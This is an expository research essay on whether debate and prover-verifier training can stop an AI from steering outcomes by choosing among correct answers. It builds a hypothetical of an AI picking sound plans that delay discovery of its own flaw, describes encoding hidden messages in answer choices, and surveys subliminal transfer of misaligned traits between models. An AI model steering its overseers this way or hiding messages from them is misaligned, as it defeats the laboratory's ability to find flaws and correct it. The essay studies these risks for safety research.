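Any number that divides both 12 and 18 must also divide their difference, 6, so no common divisor can exceed 6. A verifier can confirm this with a little arithmetic. The model may choose between proofs, but the user gets the same answer, 6, from each of them.

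A small transformer trained on accepted transcripts found the right divisor 98.8% of the time but proved that answer correct only 60.3% of the time. Adding reinforcement learning raised the proof rate to 78.3%. Training on transcripts that included the calculation's intermediate steps worked better, with a proof rate of 96.0%.

Amit and colleagues' version for tasks with many right answers uses a loss function $\ell(x, y)$, which is zero exactly when $y$ is a correct answer to $x$, and a verifier with a threshold $\lambda$. An honest prover must be able to make the verifier accept any correct answer with certainty. The verifier must reject, with high probability, any answer whose loss exceeds $\lambda$. Every correct answer can therefore earn the maximum reward.

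The definition guarantees nothing about answers between these limits. One example in the paper is counting the primes up to some number. If the threshold allows an error of 100, soundness doesn't require the verifier to reject a count off by 60. A model could also choose among the wrong counts within that tolerance.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

The game of Kirchner and colleagues rewards the prover for more than acceptance. The verifier gives each solution $z$ a score $v(x, z)$ between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the solution is correct. Let $C(x, z)$ be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. The prover earns

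$$\begin{aligned} \text{helpful role:} \quad & r\big(v(x, z),\ C(x, z)\big) \\ \text{sneaky role:} \quad & r\big(v(x, z),\ 1 - C(x, z)\big) \end{aligned}$$

The function $r$ must give a solution that suits the role a higher reward than one that doesn't, whatever their verifier scores. Between two solutions that suit the role, it must give the higher reward to the one with the higher score. The answer is part of $z$, so it affects the reward through both its correctness and the verifier's score.

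Kirchner and colleagues prove that the strategies form an equilibrium with the verifier leading if and only if the helpful prover always gives correct solutions with a score of 1 and every incorrect solution scores 0. The theorem assumes the provers can use any deterministic rule for turning questions into solutions.

The result is stated for problems with a unique final answer, but its proof uses only the correctness of whole solutions, so it also works if $C(x, z)$ indicates whether the answer is one of many acceptable answers.

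In the laboratory example, suppose the verifier gives 1 to each of the 16 sound plans and 0 to every other plan. Then for each sound plan, there is an equilibrium in which a helpful prover always proposes that plan.

In other equilibria, the verifier accepts only one of the 16 plans. It isn't penalized for wrongly rejecting the other 15 because neither prover ever presents them. The prover then has to propose the accepted plan, but the theorem still holds if that plan is one of the two that delay the discovery of the AI's flaw.

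In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues ran experiments on grade-school mathematics with models from the GPT-4 family. In each round, they first trained a verifier on a balanced mixture of correct and incorrect solutions from earlier provers, then trained the prover against it by reinforcement learning. In the main run, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier.

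For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover only to give correct final answers. It reached the highest accuracy, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and people took longer to judge them and made more mistakes. The helpful prover from the game was more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than this one. They call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax".

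Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 people to judge solutions within 45 seconds each, which produced 15,983 judgements. Over the rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, until these were as easy to judge as the starting model's. Kirchner and colleagues also report that the sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to catch, but this comes from a 10-judge pilot that they consider potentially flawed. All the results concern one fairly easy set of problems with known answers.

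### A solver and a translator

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the accuracy of Kirchner and colleagues' game-trained prover at about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. They try to recover the difference by dividing the prover's work between two models. A solver $s$, trained only for correctness, produces a solution $s(x)$. A translator $\tau$ rewrites it in a form the verifier can check.

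In its faithful role, the translator earns

$$r\big(v(x, \tau(s(x))),\ F(s(x), \tau(s(x)))\big)$$

where $F$ is 1 if the translation keeps the solver's final answer and 0 if it changes it. The function $r$ meets the same two conditions as before. In its sneaky role, the translator earns a reward for convincing the verifier of an incorrect answer.

In their Theorem 1, the verifier again commits first. The verifier and the two translators are at equilibrium if and only if the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier's check is complete and sound. Completeness here requires only that correct translations score 1. The solver may still get some questions wrong. A faithful translator then passes on the wrong answer, and a sound verifier rejects it.

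Kim and Lee tested this with Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. On 1,024 grade-school mathematics problems, the solver answered 57.0% correctly alone and 56.9% with its translator. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A single prover, trained with a method similar to that of Kirchner and colleagues, answered 22.3% correctly.

Separating the two jobs removed almost all of the accuracy loss in this test. However, Kim and Lee point out that the single prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the accuracy gap. They also ran no study with human judges, so their evidence that the translations are easier to read comes from inspecting samples.

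### The pull towards answers that are easy to check

When $r$ increases with the verifier's score, correct answers no longer all earn the same. Suppose a solution consists of an answer $y$ and an explanation $e$. The best score that the prover can get for $y$ is

$$v^*(x, y) = \max_e\, v(x, y, e)$$

and a helpful prover earns most by giving a correct answer for which $v^*$ is as high as possible. For a problem with one right final answer, this affects only the explanation. If there are many right answers, it also affects which one the user receives.

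The reward that Kirchner and colleagues found most effective in practice makes this pressure strong. They subtract the average score of a batch of solutions to the same question from each solution's score, and any solution at or below the average earns $-1$ instead. Suppose a batch consists of two correct solutions with raw scores of 2.01 and 1.99. The helpful prover earns 0.01 for the first and $-1$ for the second, so training pushes it towards the first, although both are correct and the verifier scores them almost equally.

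A prover's own limits can have a similar effect even when the verifier only accepts or rejects. Amit and colleagues' first model could find many divisors it couldn't prove correct. If a task had several correct answers, such a model would get more reward by giving the ones it could reliably prove.

Favouring easily checked answers lets people review them faster and spot mistakes more easily. It may also discourage some harmful answers. For instance, a program with a hidden back door needs extra code, which may make the program harder to check.

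Many side effects don't make an answer harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues train the verifier to predict correctness, but all 16 of the laboratory's plans are correct. A plan may score higher because its design is familiar or its budget is simple. Neither feature shows whether the plan will delay the flaw's discovery.

Suppose four of the 16 plans get the top score, and training leads the AI to pick evenly among those four. Its chance of proposing a delaying plan is 1/2 if both delaying plans are among the four, 1/4 if one is, and zero if neither is. If ease of checking is unrelated to the delay, the average over all possible sets of four is 1/8, the same as for an even choice among all 16 plans, so the pressure doesn't change the chance of delay on average.

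The score depends on the explanation $e$ as well as on $y$, so a capable prover that wants the delay could also write an especially clear justification for a delaying plan and raise that plan's score to match the others. It could do this without making a false claim.

A better verifier would weaken the pressure toward simpler plans. If it recognised every correct solution with certainty, all 16 plans would score 1, and the prover would have no reason to prefer the simpler ones. Kim and Lee's design removes this pressure from the choice of answer even with an imperfect verifier, because the solver picks the answer and earns 1 for any correct one, and the translator has to keep that answer.

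## Why a reward for correctness leaves the choice of answer free

If a question has several correct answers, a model trained for correctness can pick among them in any way without losing reward. The argument for this has three premises.

- P1: The model's reward depends on its answer only through the verdict.
- P2: The model can defend every answer in the acceptable set $S(x)$, so that the judge accepts it.
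- P3: $S(x)$ has more than one member.

Every selection rule on $S(x)$ is therefore a best response, meaning that no other way of answering earns more against the same judge and opponent.

For the proof, let the reward be 1 if the judge accepts and 0 otherwise. Let $a(y)$ be the probability that the judge accepts $y$ when the model defends it as well as it can. A model that gives each answer $y$ with probability $P(y \mid x)$ then earns on average

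$$\sum_y P(y \mid x)\, a(y) \ \leq\ \sum_y P(y \mid x) \ =\ 1$$

so nothing it does can earn more than 1. By P2, $a(y) = 1$ for every $y$ in $S(x)$. A model that gives only acceptable answers, with selection rule $q$, therefore earns

$$\sum_{y \in S(x)} q(y \mid x) \cdot 1 \ =\ 1$$

This is the maximum, and it doesn't depend on $q$. The proof doesn't use P3, but if $S(x)$ had only one member, there would be only one selection rule.

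Conversely, if the judge is sound, meaning that it accepts each answer outside $S(x)$ with probability below 1, then a model that sometimes gives such an answer earns less than 1. The best responses are then exactly the selection rules on $S(x)$. In a debate, the opponent hears the answer before arguing, so an opponent strategy that is best against each answer separately is also best against any mixture of answers. Every selection rule is therefore part of some equilibrium.

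The same tie occurs in training. Many training algorithms subtract the average reward of a batch of answers from each answer's reward, then make the above-average answers more likely. If a batch consists of 16 different sound plans and the judge accepts them all, each earns a reward of 1, which is also the average, so every difference is zero. The model learns nothing from that batch about which sound plan to propose.

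### A preference that costs nothing

Now suppose that the model also has a latent objective. Let $s(x, y)$, between 0 and 1, measure how well the answer $y$ serves it, and let $\lambda > 0$ be its weight relative to the reward. The model picks the answer that maximises

$$a(y) + \lambda\, s(x, y)$$

The first term is 1 for every answer in $S(x)$, so the model chooses the acceptable answer with the highest $s$. The size of $\lambda$ doesn't affect this choice, so even a preference a millionth as strong as the reward fully determines it.

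If $\lambda$ is large, the model might also give up reward for an unacceptable answer that serves the objective better. An answer outside $S(x)$ loses at least $1 - \epsilon_s$ in reward, where $\epsilon_s$ is the soundness error, and gains at most $\lambda$ from the objective. So if $\lambda < 1 - \epsilon_s$, the model always answers correctly, as the theorems promise, and chooses the correct answer that best serves the objective.

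In the laboratory example, let $s = 1$ for the two plans that delay the discovery of the AI's flaw and $s = 0$ for the other 14. An AI that picks at random chooses a delaying plan 12.5% of the time and earns an average reward of $1 + \lambda/8$, while an AI that always picks a delaying plan earns $1 + \lambda$. The judge's part of the reward is 1 in both cases. Over 100 such questions, the first AI would pick about 12 or 13 delaying plans and the second would pick 100, but the laboratory would record 100 accepted plans for each.

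Real protocols sometimes reject a correct answer. If the completeness error is $\eta$, the judge accepts each answer in $S(x)$ with probability at least $1 - \eta$. The model's preferred answer in $S(x)$ therefore has an expected reward of at least $1 - \eta$. No answer can have an expected reward above 1, so steering lowers the expected reward by at most $\eta$ per question. With $\eta = 0.01$, an AI that steers on all 100 questions loses at most one extra debate on average.

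The strength of the preference matters a little. The model is sure to choose a delaying plan if $\lambda > \eta$, but small differences in how often the plans win may outweigh a weaker preference. A single debate with a completeness of 3/5 has $\eta = 2/5$, so steering toward a delaying plan could reduce the model's chance of winning by up to 2/5. Majority verdicts over repeated debates reduce $\eta$, so a more reliable protocol lowers this maximum reduction.

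### How much a choice can carry

A free choice among 16 plans carries $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits of information. To use them, the model numbers the plans from 0000 to 1111, splits a message into groups of four bits, and proposes the plan whose number matches the next group. Anyone with the same numbering can read the message. Over a hundred questions, the model can send 400 bits while proposing only sound plans. That is enough for 50 characters of ordinary text or a 256-bit encryption key.

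Steering uses up some of this capacity. A model that proposes only the two delaying plans uses three of its four bits for steering and has one left for a message. A model that sends a well-encrypted message, whose bits look random, proposes all 16 plans about equally often, so counting the plans would not distinguish it from a model that picks at random and sends no message.

Practical tasks can leave a model far more than sixteen options. In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving (2025) expect this freedom to reach thousands of bits, since a model writing hundreds of lines of code can vary the whitespace, comments and variable names.

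They also give the exploitable search problem a formal statement. An agent $A$ receives an input $x$ from a distribution $\mu$ and returns an output $A(x)$, which a known reward $R(x, y)$ scores between 0 and 1. Finding the best possible output is usually infeasible, so they compare $A$ with $A^*$, an agent whose average reward is near-optimal. The agent has to stay within some $\varepsilon$ of it:

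$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\big[R(x, A(x))\big] \ \geq\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\big[R(x, A^*(x))\big] - \varepsilon$$

Within this limit, the agent pursues one of two goals. It may try to maximise a secret reward, which is another function of its outputs, like $s$ above. Or it may try to create a covert channel, where it holds some extra bits $z$, unrelated to the question, and chooses $y$ so that somebody can recover them. We measure its success at this by the Shannon capacity of the channel from $z$ to $y$, which is the largest number of bits per answer that a reader could reliably recover. The problem is to design a game whose approximate equilibria block at least one of these goals while the average reward stays within $\varepsilon$.

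Pfau and Irving care mostly about the secret reward, but defining it requires mentioning an objective that nobody outside the model knows. Channel capacity can be defined without such an objective, and they argue that, roughly, an agent that can't use its choice of answer as a high-capacity channel will also have difficulty optimising a secret reward.

A model might have any one of 16 secret objectives, each best served by a different plan. If it can choose the plan that best serves its objective, its choice reveals which objective it has, so the choice is a 4-bit channel. If the protocol closes this channel, the model can't adapt its plan to its objective.

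But an answer can be harmful even if the prover can't use it to send a hidden message. If the verifier accepts only one of the 16 plans, as in some equilibria of Kirchner and colleagues' game, the prover can't send even one bit through its choice, but that plan may still be one that causes delay.

The formal problem gives the agent more freedom than exact ties alone would, because $\varepsilon$ also permits some bad answers. Suppose a sound plan earns 1, an unsound plan earns 0, and $A^*$ is always right. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent may propose an unsound plan on one question in 100 and choose freely among the sound plans on the other 99.

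### Traits that pass through a filter

Experiments on language models show that a choice among acceptable outputs can carry information. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) and published a later version in *Nature* in April 2026.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe the experimental design in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The experimenters give a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love owls." They ask it to continue short sequences of numbers with up to ten more values of at most three digits each, and discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. A "student" that starts from the same base model trains on the remaining sequences without the instruction. The experimenters then ask the student for its favourite animal.

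Each prompt is a search problem, and any correctly formatted list is an acceptable answer. With 1,000 possible values in each of ten places, there are $10^{30}$ full-length lists, so the choice of list can carry about 100 bits. The filter checks that the list is acceptable but doesn't affect which acceptable list the teacher picks.

EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados* reports that in the *Nature* experiments, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite animal. Both teacher and student were versions of GPT-4.1. Students of misaligned teachers also became misaligned and encouraged crime and violence, even when the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations such as 666.

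The effect depends heavily on a shared base model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that the love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In their own test, they trained a teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student with the same base improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1% accuracy, while a control student trained on the untrained model's answers scored 26.6%. A student from a different model family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer between different models is possible when the prompts cover many subjects. Feng and colleagues think such data may contain faint traces of the preference that a careful reader could find.

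Nobody asked the teacher to hide a message in the numbers or rewarded it for influencing a student. The instruction about owls changes the teacher's internal state, and this slightly changes which numbers it picks. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives evidence that the signal comes from structure in the model's weights that has no conceptual meaning. Adding the same kind of random noise to the teacher's and the student's weights made the transfer 1.9 times as large in one model family and 1.3 times as large in another.

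One variant isolates the act of selection. It uses an existing collection of prompts, each with a preferred response $r^+$ and a rejected response $r^-$. A model $\pi$ scores each item by how much an instruction $c$, such as "You really love owls," shifts it towards the preferred response:

$$w = \log \frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p, c)}{\pi(r^- \mid p, c)} - \log \frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p)}{\pi(r^- \mid p)}$$

where $p$ is the prompt. The experimenters keep only the highest-scoring items and train a student on them. They write no new text, so the preference enters the data through the decision about which items to keep. Feng and colleagues found that the preference transferred on some datasets and training settings but not on others.

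Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider it a fragile by-product of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it also depended on context. One student model named the wolf 50.4% of the time when the test used the same opening instructions as training and 12.9% when the test had none, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

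Feng and colleagues reply that the earlier comparison used a single learning rate for every size of add-on. When the rate was tuned for each size, the smallest add-on transferred the preference best. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. So the effect doesn't require LoRA, although it varies greatly with the training method.

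Traits more complex than animal preferences have also passed through number sequences. Dubiński and colleagues made a teacher that cheats in a chess environment where cheating is the only way to win. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. This student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the likeliest next tokens, which contain more information than the numbers the teacher picked. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, and the student learned only from 4.5 million sequences of the teacher's picked numbers. At its peak, the student answered in French on 17.0% of prompts with female names and never on prompts with male names.

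In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a filter for correctness than the cheating and French examples did. They trained teacher models to give harmful answers in one area, collected their answers to ordinary prompts, and had another model remove any that looked incoherent or misaligned. Student models trained on the remaining text gave misaligned answers to 57.6% of test prompts on average, compared with 6.7% for the base model. The filter may have missed faint traces of bad advice.

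Askin and colleagues also trained students to match a misaligned teacher's probabilities on reference solutions to mathematics problems, which the teacher had neither written nor chosen. The students' misalignment rate rose to 21.8%. The choice of answer can't explain this result, because the students learned the misalignment from the teacher's probabilities. But the result does show that a student can acquire a teacher's trait even when the training text is correct.

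The receiver in all these experiments is a model that trains on thousands of outputs. These experiments give no evidence that a free choice of answer would affect a person who reads one plan, or that any model would use the channel on purpose.

### Where the premises are weak

P1 is false for most real training, because developers also reward qualities such as style and usefulness. Let $g(y)$ be the model's score for everything except correctness. If the model gives its favourite answer instead of the best-scoring acceptable one, it now loses the difference in $g$ between them. If the best plan scores 0.9 and the better of the two delaying plans scores 0.8, steering lowers the score by 0.1, and an AI with $\lambda < 0.1$ won't do it.

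A broader reward therefore deters weak preferences only where the choice of answer changes the score. If renaming a variable doesn't change the score, the top-scoring program has as many equally good versions as there are ways to name its variables. This freedom is more useful for sending a message than for delaying the discovery of a flaw. The effect on the laboratory's plans depends on whether the judges have any reason to care which equipment a plan ties up. In the discussion of Pfau and Irving's post, one commenter argues that comparing answers in pairs would favour advice that points out an overlooked problem, if the judge can recognise the problem.

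P2 can fail because some correct answers are harder to defend than others, for instance if the only arguments for them are unstable. The argument then applies to the smaller set of answers that the model can defend. Say it can defend $m$ of the 16 plans, and that which $m$ has nothing to do with the flaw. A steering AI fails only if both delaying plans are among the $16 - m$ that it can't defend. Its chance of success is

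$$1 - \frac{(16 - m)(15 - m)}{16 \cdot 15}$$

| Plans the AI can defend | Bits per choice | Chance that a steering AI can propose a delaying plan |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 100% |
| 12 | 3.6 | 95% |
| 8 | 3 | 77% |
| 4 | 2 | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 24% |
| 1 | 0 | 12.5% |

A random pick has a 12.5% chance in every row. Losing a quarter of the plans barely hinders the steering AI, which keeps some advantage over a random pick until only one plan is left. The risk is lower if harmful answers are harder to defend than harmless ones, as may be true of a program with a back door, but the two delaying plans are as sound as the rest.

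P3 fails for questions with one right answer, such as most school mathematics. Askin and colleagues have some evidence that the room a prompt leaves for different answers matters. They asked a language model to rate how much opportunity each prompt gave for a coherent but misaligned answer. After training on harmful data, models gave more misaligned answers to the prompts with higher ratings. In the experiments with misaligned teachers, students trained on the teachers' solutions to mathematics problems reached a misalignment rate of 25.6%, against 57.6% for students trained on answers to everyday prompts. The mathematics students had the lower rate even though they saw about six times as many examples per round. Mathematics also differs from everyday advice in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer acceptable answers.

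The most serious objection accepts all three premises and denies that they are a reason to worry. A model that is free to choose harmful answers may have no inclination to do so. Something has to settle the choice, and in an ordinary model it may simply be habit. Many training methods penalise the model for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is

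$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \ \propto\ \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x, y)/\beta}$$

Two answers with equal reward have the same exponential factor, so training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. If one in eight of the starting model's sound plans was a delaying plan, that fraction will be the same after training. Without the penalty, training may amplify the model's existing tendencies. In the simplest algorithms, while some answers still fail, each update strengthens the accepted answers in proportion to how often the model already gives them.

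So if the starting model has harmless habits, it may well keep them. Askin and colleagues found that dispositions of both kinds can pass from teacher to student. Training on an aligned teacher's answers brought misaligned students back almost to the base model's level. Most current models probably settle most free choices by habit rather than by plan, which would make the steering AI a worst case. But habits can also do harm. A model that has read many papers with the same experimental design may keep proposing it, and that design may happen to occupy the equipment that would have revealed the flaw.

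When the premises hold and only some of the acceptable answers are harmful, a model can give a harmful one with any probability $p$ from 0 to 1 and still make no errors and earn the maximum reward. The guarantee therefore does not bound $p$. This argument does not come from the theorems about debate and prover-verifier games.

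## Being honest in every claim while steering the outcome

An AI that always proposes a delaying plan never has to say anything false, because the plan is sound. This isn't lying, and it is only sometimes misleading, so the behaviour needs its own definition.

As before, let $s(x, y)$ measure how well the answer $y$ serves a latent objective. Let $q_s$ be the model's selection rule while it pursues that objective, and let $q_0$ be the rule the same model would use without it. The model is strategically honest about a question $x$ if two conditions hold:

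- It answers with a member of $S(x)$, and every claim it makes in giving or defending the answer is true and matches what it believes.
- The objective shifts its choice towards answers that serve the objective:

$$\sum_{y \in S(x)} q_s(y \mid x)\, s(x, y) \ >\ \sum_{y \in S(x)} q_0(y \mid x)\, s(x, y)$$

If an AI always picks a delaying plan but would otherwise pick at random, the left side is 1 and the right side is 1/8. When the answer is a list of facts, $y$ is the whole list, so the definition also covers which facts the AI chooses to mention.

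The objective doesn't have to be harmful. An AI that quietly preferred whichever sound plan used the least electricity would be strategically honest too.

### Four things it resembles

On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies when he tells someone something he believes is false, intending them to believe it. The statement may turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies to his interrogators by saying that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade is in fact there. A strategically honest model never lies in this sense, because it believes everything it claims.

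*Truthful AI* (2021) defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker has strategically selected for its own benefit, with little or no effort to make it truthful. This definition doesn't mention belief. A strategically honest speaker also selects statements for its own benefit, but chooses only from true ones.

**Misleading by true statements.** The encyclopedia gives the example of John, who asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. Her reply is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such a reply a palter, and a few count it as a lie.

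Mary's reply works only if John comes to believe something false, whereas the delaying plan works even if everything the laboratory believes is true. In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, Carson describes deception as, roughly, intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, and he discusses preventing people from acquiring true beliefs separately. The delaying plan prevents the laboratory from acquiring a true belief about the flaw.

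The laboratory may assume that the AI chose the plan with only the laboratory's interests in mind. If the AI intends the laboratory to believe this, it is misleading the laboratory about its motives, even though it is telling the truth about the plan.

An AI might withhold information that somebody asked for. Suppose the laboratory's staff ask whether the plan would tie up their only electron microscope, and the AI changes the subject. On the traditional definition this isn't a lie, because the AI has made no statement about the microscope, although some writers count withholding with intent to deceive as lying. Either way, the staff can notice that they got no answer, and a judge can hold this against the AI. A strategically honest AI would say "yes, for six weeks," which would barely reduce its influence over the decision if nobody at the laboratory knows why the microscope matters.

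**Honest choice with no further aim.** Another AI might propose the same delaying plan because it was the first sound plan it thought of. Its answer and its defence could match the steering AI's word for word. But if the plan had not delayed the discovery, the steering AI would have chosen a different plan, while the other AI would still have proposed this one. Nobody can see this difference in a single answer. Since a habit of choosing the first sound plan can do the same harm, ruling out strategic honesty would not rule out harmful choices.

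### An adviser, a programmer and an expert

A client asks a financial adviser for a fund that tracks world share prices and charges less than 0.3% a year. Five funds qualify, and the adviser names the one his brother manages. A debate about this answer would check whether the fund tracks world share prices and whether its fee is below the limit, and both claims are true. An opponent could point out that four other funds also qualify, but that wouldn't refute anything the adviser said. If he had called it the best fund for the client, a debate would have had to compare the five funds, and the claim might have been false.

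A company asks a programmer for a login system, and he finds four designs that meet its specification. He picks the one that relies on a software library maintained by a single volunteer, because he expects to gain access to the volunteer's account next year and could then slip malicious code into an update. A debate would check that the code meets the specification and that the library has no known vulnerability. Both are true on the day of the review. The programmer hasn't claimed that this design is as hard to attack as the other three, which would be false. If the specification had required that, this design would fall outside $S(x)$, and an opponent could win by saying so.

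The third case depends more on the wording of the question. Of 12 sound trials of a drug for back pain, five found a benefit and seven found none. A hospital consults an expert who wants the drug to sell, and she describes only the five favourable trials, each accurately.

If the hospital had asked for examples of trials that found a benefit, her opponent in a debate would check the five descriptions and find nothing false. If it had asked for all the trials, her list would be wrong because it is incomplete. If it had asked whether the drug works and she had said yes, her opponent could dispute that claim by bringing up the other seven trials.

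The expert is also the most likely of the three to be misleading someone. If she thinks the drug doesn't work and hopes the hospital will conclude that it does, she is doing what Mary did to John. The adviser and the programmer don't need their listeners to draw any false conclusion about the fund or the code.

In each case, one more question would have produced a claim that a debate could test. But the client would have had to think to ask about the adviser's family, and the company would have had to think to ask who maintains a library.

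### Which kind of honesty reaches the choice

Whether a guarantee of honesty would help depends on what "honesty" means. It can mean that a system's outputs are correct. *Truthful AI* calls a system truthful if it mostly avoids stating falsehoods. The theorems about debate guarantee this kind of honesty.

Honesty can also mean that a system's statements match its beliefs. *Truthful AI* defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it doesn't believe. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test for language models, measures honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the facts. "Beliefs" here means information that the model has consistently internalised and that guides its answers. A model that sincerely repeats a common error is honest but inaccurate on this test.

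Neither meaning of honesty constrains which correct answer the AI chooses, because both apply to claims one at a time. The AI can defend any of the sound plans using only claims that are true and that it believes.

A stricter standard is full candour about the reasons for a choice. An AI that met it would tell the laboratory that it picked the plan because of the delay. This standard does apply to selection. If the steering AI said "I chose this plan because it is cheap", it would be making a false claim about how it selected its answer.

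However, an AI that merely avoids falsehoods need not volunteer its reasons, so somebody has to ask for them. *Truthful AI* proposes truthfulness amplification, which means asking a truthful system further questions to find out whether an earlier statement was misleading. One suggested question is whether a trusted third party would judge the statement misleading.

The wording of the question also matters. If the laboratory asks why the AI likes the plan, the AI can truthfully answer that the design is simple. A better question is "Did anything besides our three conditions affect your choice?", because it has only one true answer, yes or no. The steering AI must then either admit that something else did or lie, and if it lies, it is no longer strategically honest.

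The AI loses reward for the lie only if the judge can detect it. A judge can check the plan's cost by reading the budget, but the evidence about the AI's reasons is inside the AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with beliefs. Researchers can sometimes work out what a system believes by examining its internals, but when they can't, honesty in the sense of saying what it believes is "operationally undefined". A model's reasons for choosing one sound plan over another are probably at least as hard to establish as its beliefs about simple facts.

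If the judge accepts any plausible reason for the AI's choice of answer, a true explanation and an invented one earn the same reward. The AI can then choose its explanation as freely as it chose its answer, and it can lie about its reasons.

The laboratory could also look for a pattern over many answers. An AI that picked at random would propose delaying plans five times in a row with probability $(1/8)^5$, or about one in 33,000. But to recognize such a run, the laboratory would need to know which plans delay the discovery of the flaw, and it doesn't yet know that there is a flaw.

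Candour also requires self-knowledge. A language model that has acquired a preference by training on another model's lists of numbers may be unable to explain accurately why it favours certain answers. It could sincerely but wrongly report that it had no particular reason.

### A prosecutor who reports everything

A speaker can steer a listener with true statements even if the listener reasons perfectly and knows what the speaker wants. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the judge wants the just verdict. Both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

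The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows which investigation he chose.

Without any evidence, the judge always acquits. If the investigation revealed the truth every time, she would convict in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always points to guilt ($g$) when the defendant is guilty and often does so when the defendant is innocent:

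$$\Pr(g \mid \text{guilty}) = 1, \qquad \Pr(g \mid \text{innocent}) = \tfrac{3}{7}$$

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation points to all 30 of the guilty and to $70 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 30$ of the innocent. When the judge hears the result $g$, she therefore calculates

$$\Pr(\text{guilty} \mid g) = \frac{30}{30 + 30} = \frac{1}{2}$$

This is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts 60 of the 100 defendants. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

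No investigation could get the prosecutor more than 60 convictions. Only 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so on average at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty.

The judge gets no benefit from the evidence. Out of 100 defendants, she convicts 30 who are innocent. If she had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone, she would have acquitted 30 guilty people, the same number of mistakes. Yet the prosecutor told her nothing false, and she drew the correct conclusion from every report.

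The prosecutor differs from an AI in a debate because he commits to an investigation before he knows what it will show, and he can't hide the result. An AI that proposes a plan usually makes no such commitment, and it can look over the sound plans before it picks one. In a debate, the AI also faces an informed opponent, unlike the prosecutor.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating with the judge would gain the prosecutor more than commitment does. They also show that letting him conceal results would not change the outcome, provided that the judge can verify what he does say and knows which investigation he ran, because she can then draw her own conclusions from what he leaves out.

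So 60% is the most he can achieve against a judge who understands the situation. A judge who doesn't can do much worse. Suppose the prosecutor secretly runs three independent tests, each with the error rates above, and reports a single result that points to guilt if he gets one. The judge thinks he ran only one test. The chance that at least one of the three tests points to an innocent defendant is

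$$1 - \left(\tfrac{4}{7}\right)^3 \approx 0.81$$

which applies to about 57 of the 70 innocent people. The judge now convicts about 87 defendants out of 100, and nearly two thirds of them are innocent. The prosecutor's reports are still true. US law forbids this kind of concealment. In *Brady v. Maryland*, which Kamenica and Gentzkow cite in support of their assumption, the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused.

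The laboratory is more like this second judge. It doesn't know that its AI has a preference, so it has no reason to wonder why the AI named this plan and left out the others.

### True posts and a false conclusion

Selected evidence can also steer language models. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models believe rumours by showing them only true social media posts. They took tweets about six news events, including the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and the Germanwings plane crash, from an earlier labelled dataset. Their evidence pool contained 4,950 tweets labelled as true or as not rumours, and their targets were 1,090 rumours labelled as false or unverified.

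The attackers are three language models. A "Writer" uses the true tweets to draft a story that leans towards the rumour. An "Editor" cuts the story into separate posts, about seven on average for the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, and puts them in an order that suggests false causal links. A "Director" checks the work of both against the evidence pool, estimates how convincing it would be, and sends it back with criticism until it is convincing enough. Accounts the attackers control then publish the posts among ordinary ones.

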